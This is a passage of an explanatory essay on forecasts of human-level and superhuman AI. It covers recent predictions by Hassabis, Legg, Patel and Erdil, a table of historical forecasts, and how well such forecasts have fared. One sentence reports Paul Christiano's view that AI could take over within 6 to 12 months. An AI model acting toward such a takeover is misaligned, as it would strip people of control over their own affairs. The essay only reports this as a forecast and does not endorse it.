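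Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

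Google DeepMind's leaders forecast something less extreme. In October, Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to the news site Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can, though it need not match the best people at any of them.

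Patel's dates have moved further. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn a job as easily as a person does. In early 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

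Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In the 2023 discussion with Cotra, his median for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was about forty years away, so his timeline has also shortened considerably. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a later date still. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer and autumn results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their minds since.

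| Forecaster | Year made | Date given | Predicted event | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | about 2000 | Machine fools 30% of judges for five minutes | Happened, about 25 years late |
| Newell and Simon | 1958 | 1968 | Computer is world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1965 | 1985 | Machines can do any human work | Has not happened |
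| Good | 1965 | by 2000 | Ultraintelligent machine | Has not happened |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | Cheap computers as fast as a brain | Happened, by his estimate of the brain |
| Bostrom | 1998 | by 2033 | Superintelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 and 2045 | Human-level machines, then the singularity | Open |
| AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Open; a larger survey gave 2047 in 2023 |
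| Brooks | 2017 | after 2117 | Machines as intelligent and conscious as people | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2052 | Transformative model becomes affordable | Open; Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | 2050 | AGI for non-physical work, if it comes by 2100 | Open |
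| Erdil | 2026 | 2040 | Full automation | Open |
| Patel | 2026 | by 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Open |
| Hassabis | 2026 | 2028 to 2029 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Open |
| Legg | 2026 | before 2028 (65% chance) | Typical human cognitive abilities | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | 2027 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Open |

### Whether it is always twenty years away

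People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions and found that the most common was 15 to 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before they expect to die.

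Armstrong and Sotala also reported, wrongly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

The surveys do not show the expected date moving back by a year every year, as it would if the rule held. Researchers put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, so the expected date stayed near 2060 for six years and then moved forward to about 2047. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), however, found that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, much faster than the rule predicts. Researchers new to the survey in 2019 gave 2060.

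The early optimists were also less typical than their fame suggests. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, the largest group thought machines were more than fifty years from adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of excitement to the years from 1956 to 1973 and thinks people often exaggerate how excited researchers were even then. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow commercial problem, and few researchers then promised human-level machines. So the failed forecasts from prominent researchers came in one clear wave rather than steadily over seventy years.

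### Tasks that came early

Distant forecasts are hard to score because no one who reads a prediction of "centuries" will live to see its date pass. Near forecasts do reach their dates, so any list of failed dates will come mostly from optimists, whichever side is right. A fairer comparison uses the particular tasks people said machines would or wouldn't do.

In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. A computer did so 19 years later. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

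Forecasts for research mathematics were further out. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 22 years and to solve famous unsolved problems in 27. In December 2024 the median answer for the unsolved problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of those experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had expected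 such progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

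Some of them did worse than that verdict suggests. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be smarter than people by 2025, and in 2024 that it would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. In 2019 he promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Todd's 18 months were also a period of unusually fast progress, and the most dramatic misses were in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

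Over a longer period, forecasters look less biased. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's milestones and found that the experts had set six dates too early and six too late. Open Philanthropy analysed a forecasting tournament on Metaculus and found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

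The optimists of the 1960s expected machines with general ability decades too early. Sceptics in the last ten years have made the opposite mistake about particular abilities, which arrived decades sooner than they predicted. The sceptics' errors are more relevant to the next few years because they are more recent and involve methods still in use. But most of them concern work that a computer or an expert can mark quickly, so they are weaker evidence about when machines will be able to learn a job over several years, an ability for which no forecast has yet proved too pessimistic.

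### Who gets asked, and what they stand to gain

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may favour optimists, because respondents have chosen to work on AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organisers tried to avoid adding to any such bias. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published in the six venues, offered payment for responding, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, so in that respect the sample leans towards late dates.

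A more serious difficulty is that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters, who do, usually know less about AI and did worse than the experts on recent benchmarks. No human-level machine has arrived yet, so neither group has a record of correctly predicting when one will.

Selection also happens after the survey. Adamczewski found that journalists and other writers have reported the 2047 date for tasks far more widely than the 2116 date for jobs, although both come from the same survey. Success also affects whose forecasts get reported. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews names several people who staked most of their careers on AI, a bet that Matthews once thought was bad and now admits has succeeded enormously. These people are well known today, and reporters ask for their forecasts. Reporters are less likely to ask people who bet on technologies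 that failed, so the record of today's famous names looks better than the record of everyone who made such a bet.

AI companies need investors to expect fast progress, because they have promised to spend far more than they earn. Early dates also help people who want to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for an urgent pause, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cited the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Sceptics who have spent years calling AI overhyped have reputations to protect.

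You can't tell from a forecaster's interests whether they will overestimate or underestimate progress. Erdil co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI agents, yet he expects a longer wait than Hassabis or Legg. In Todd's comparison, company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, overestimated progress only slightly, while superforecasters, who had little at stake, underestimated it most.
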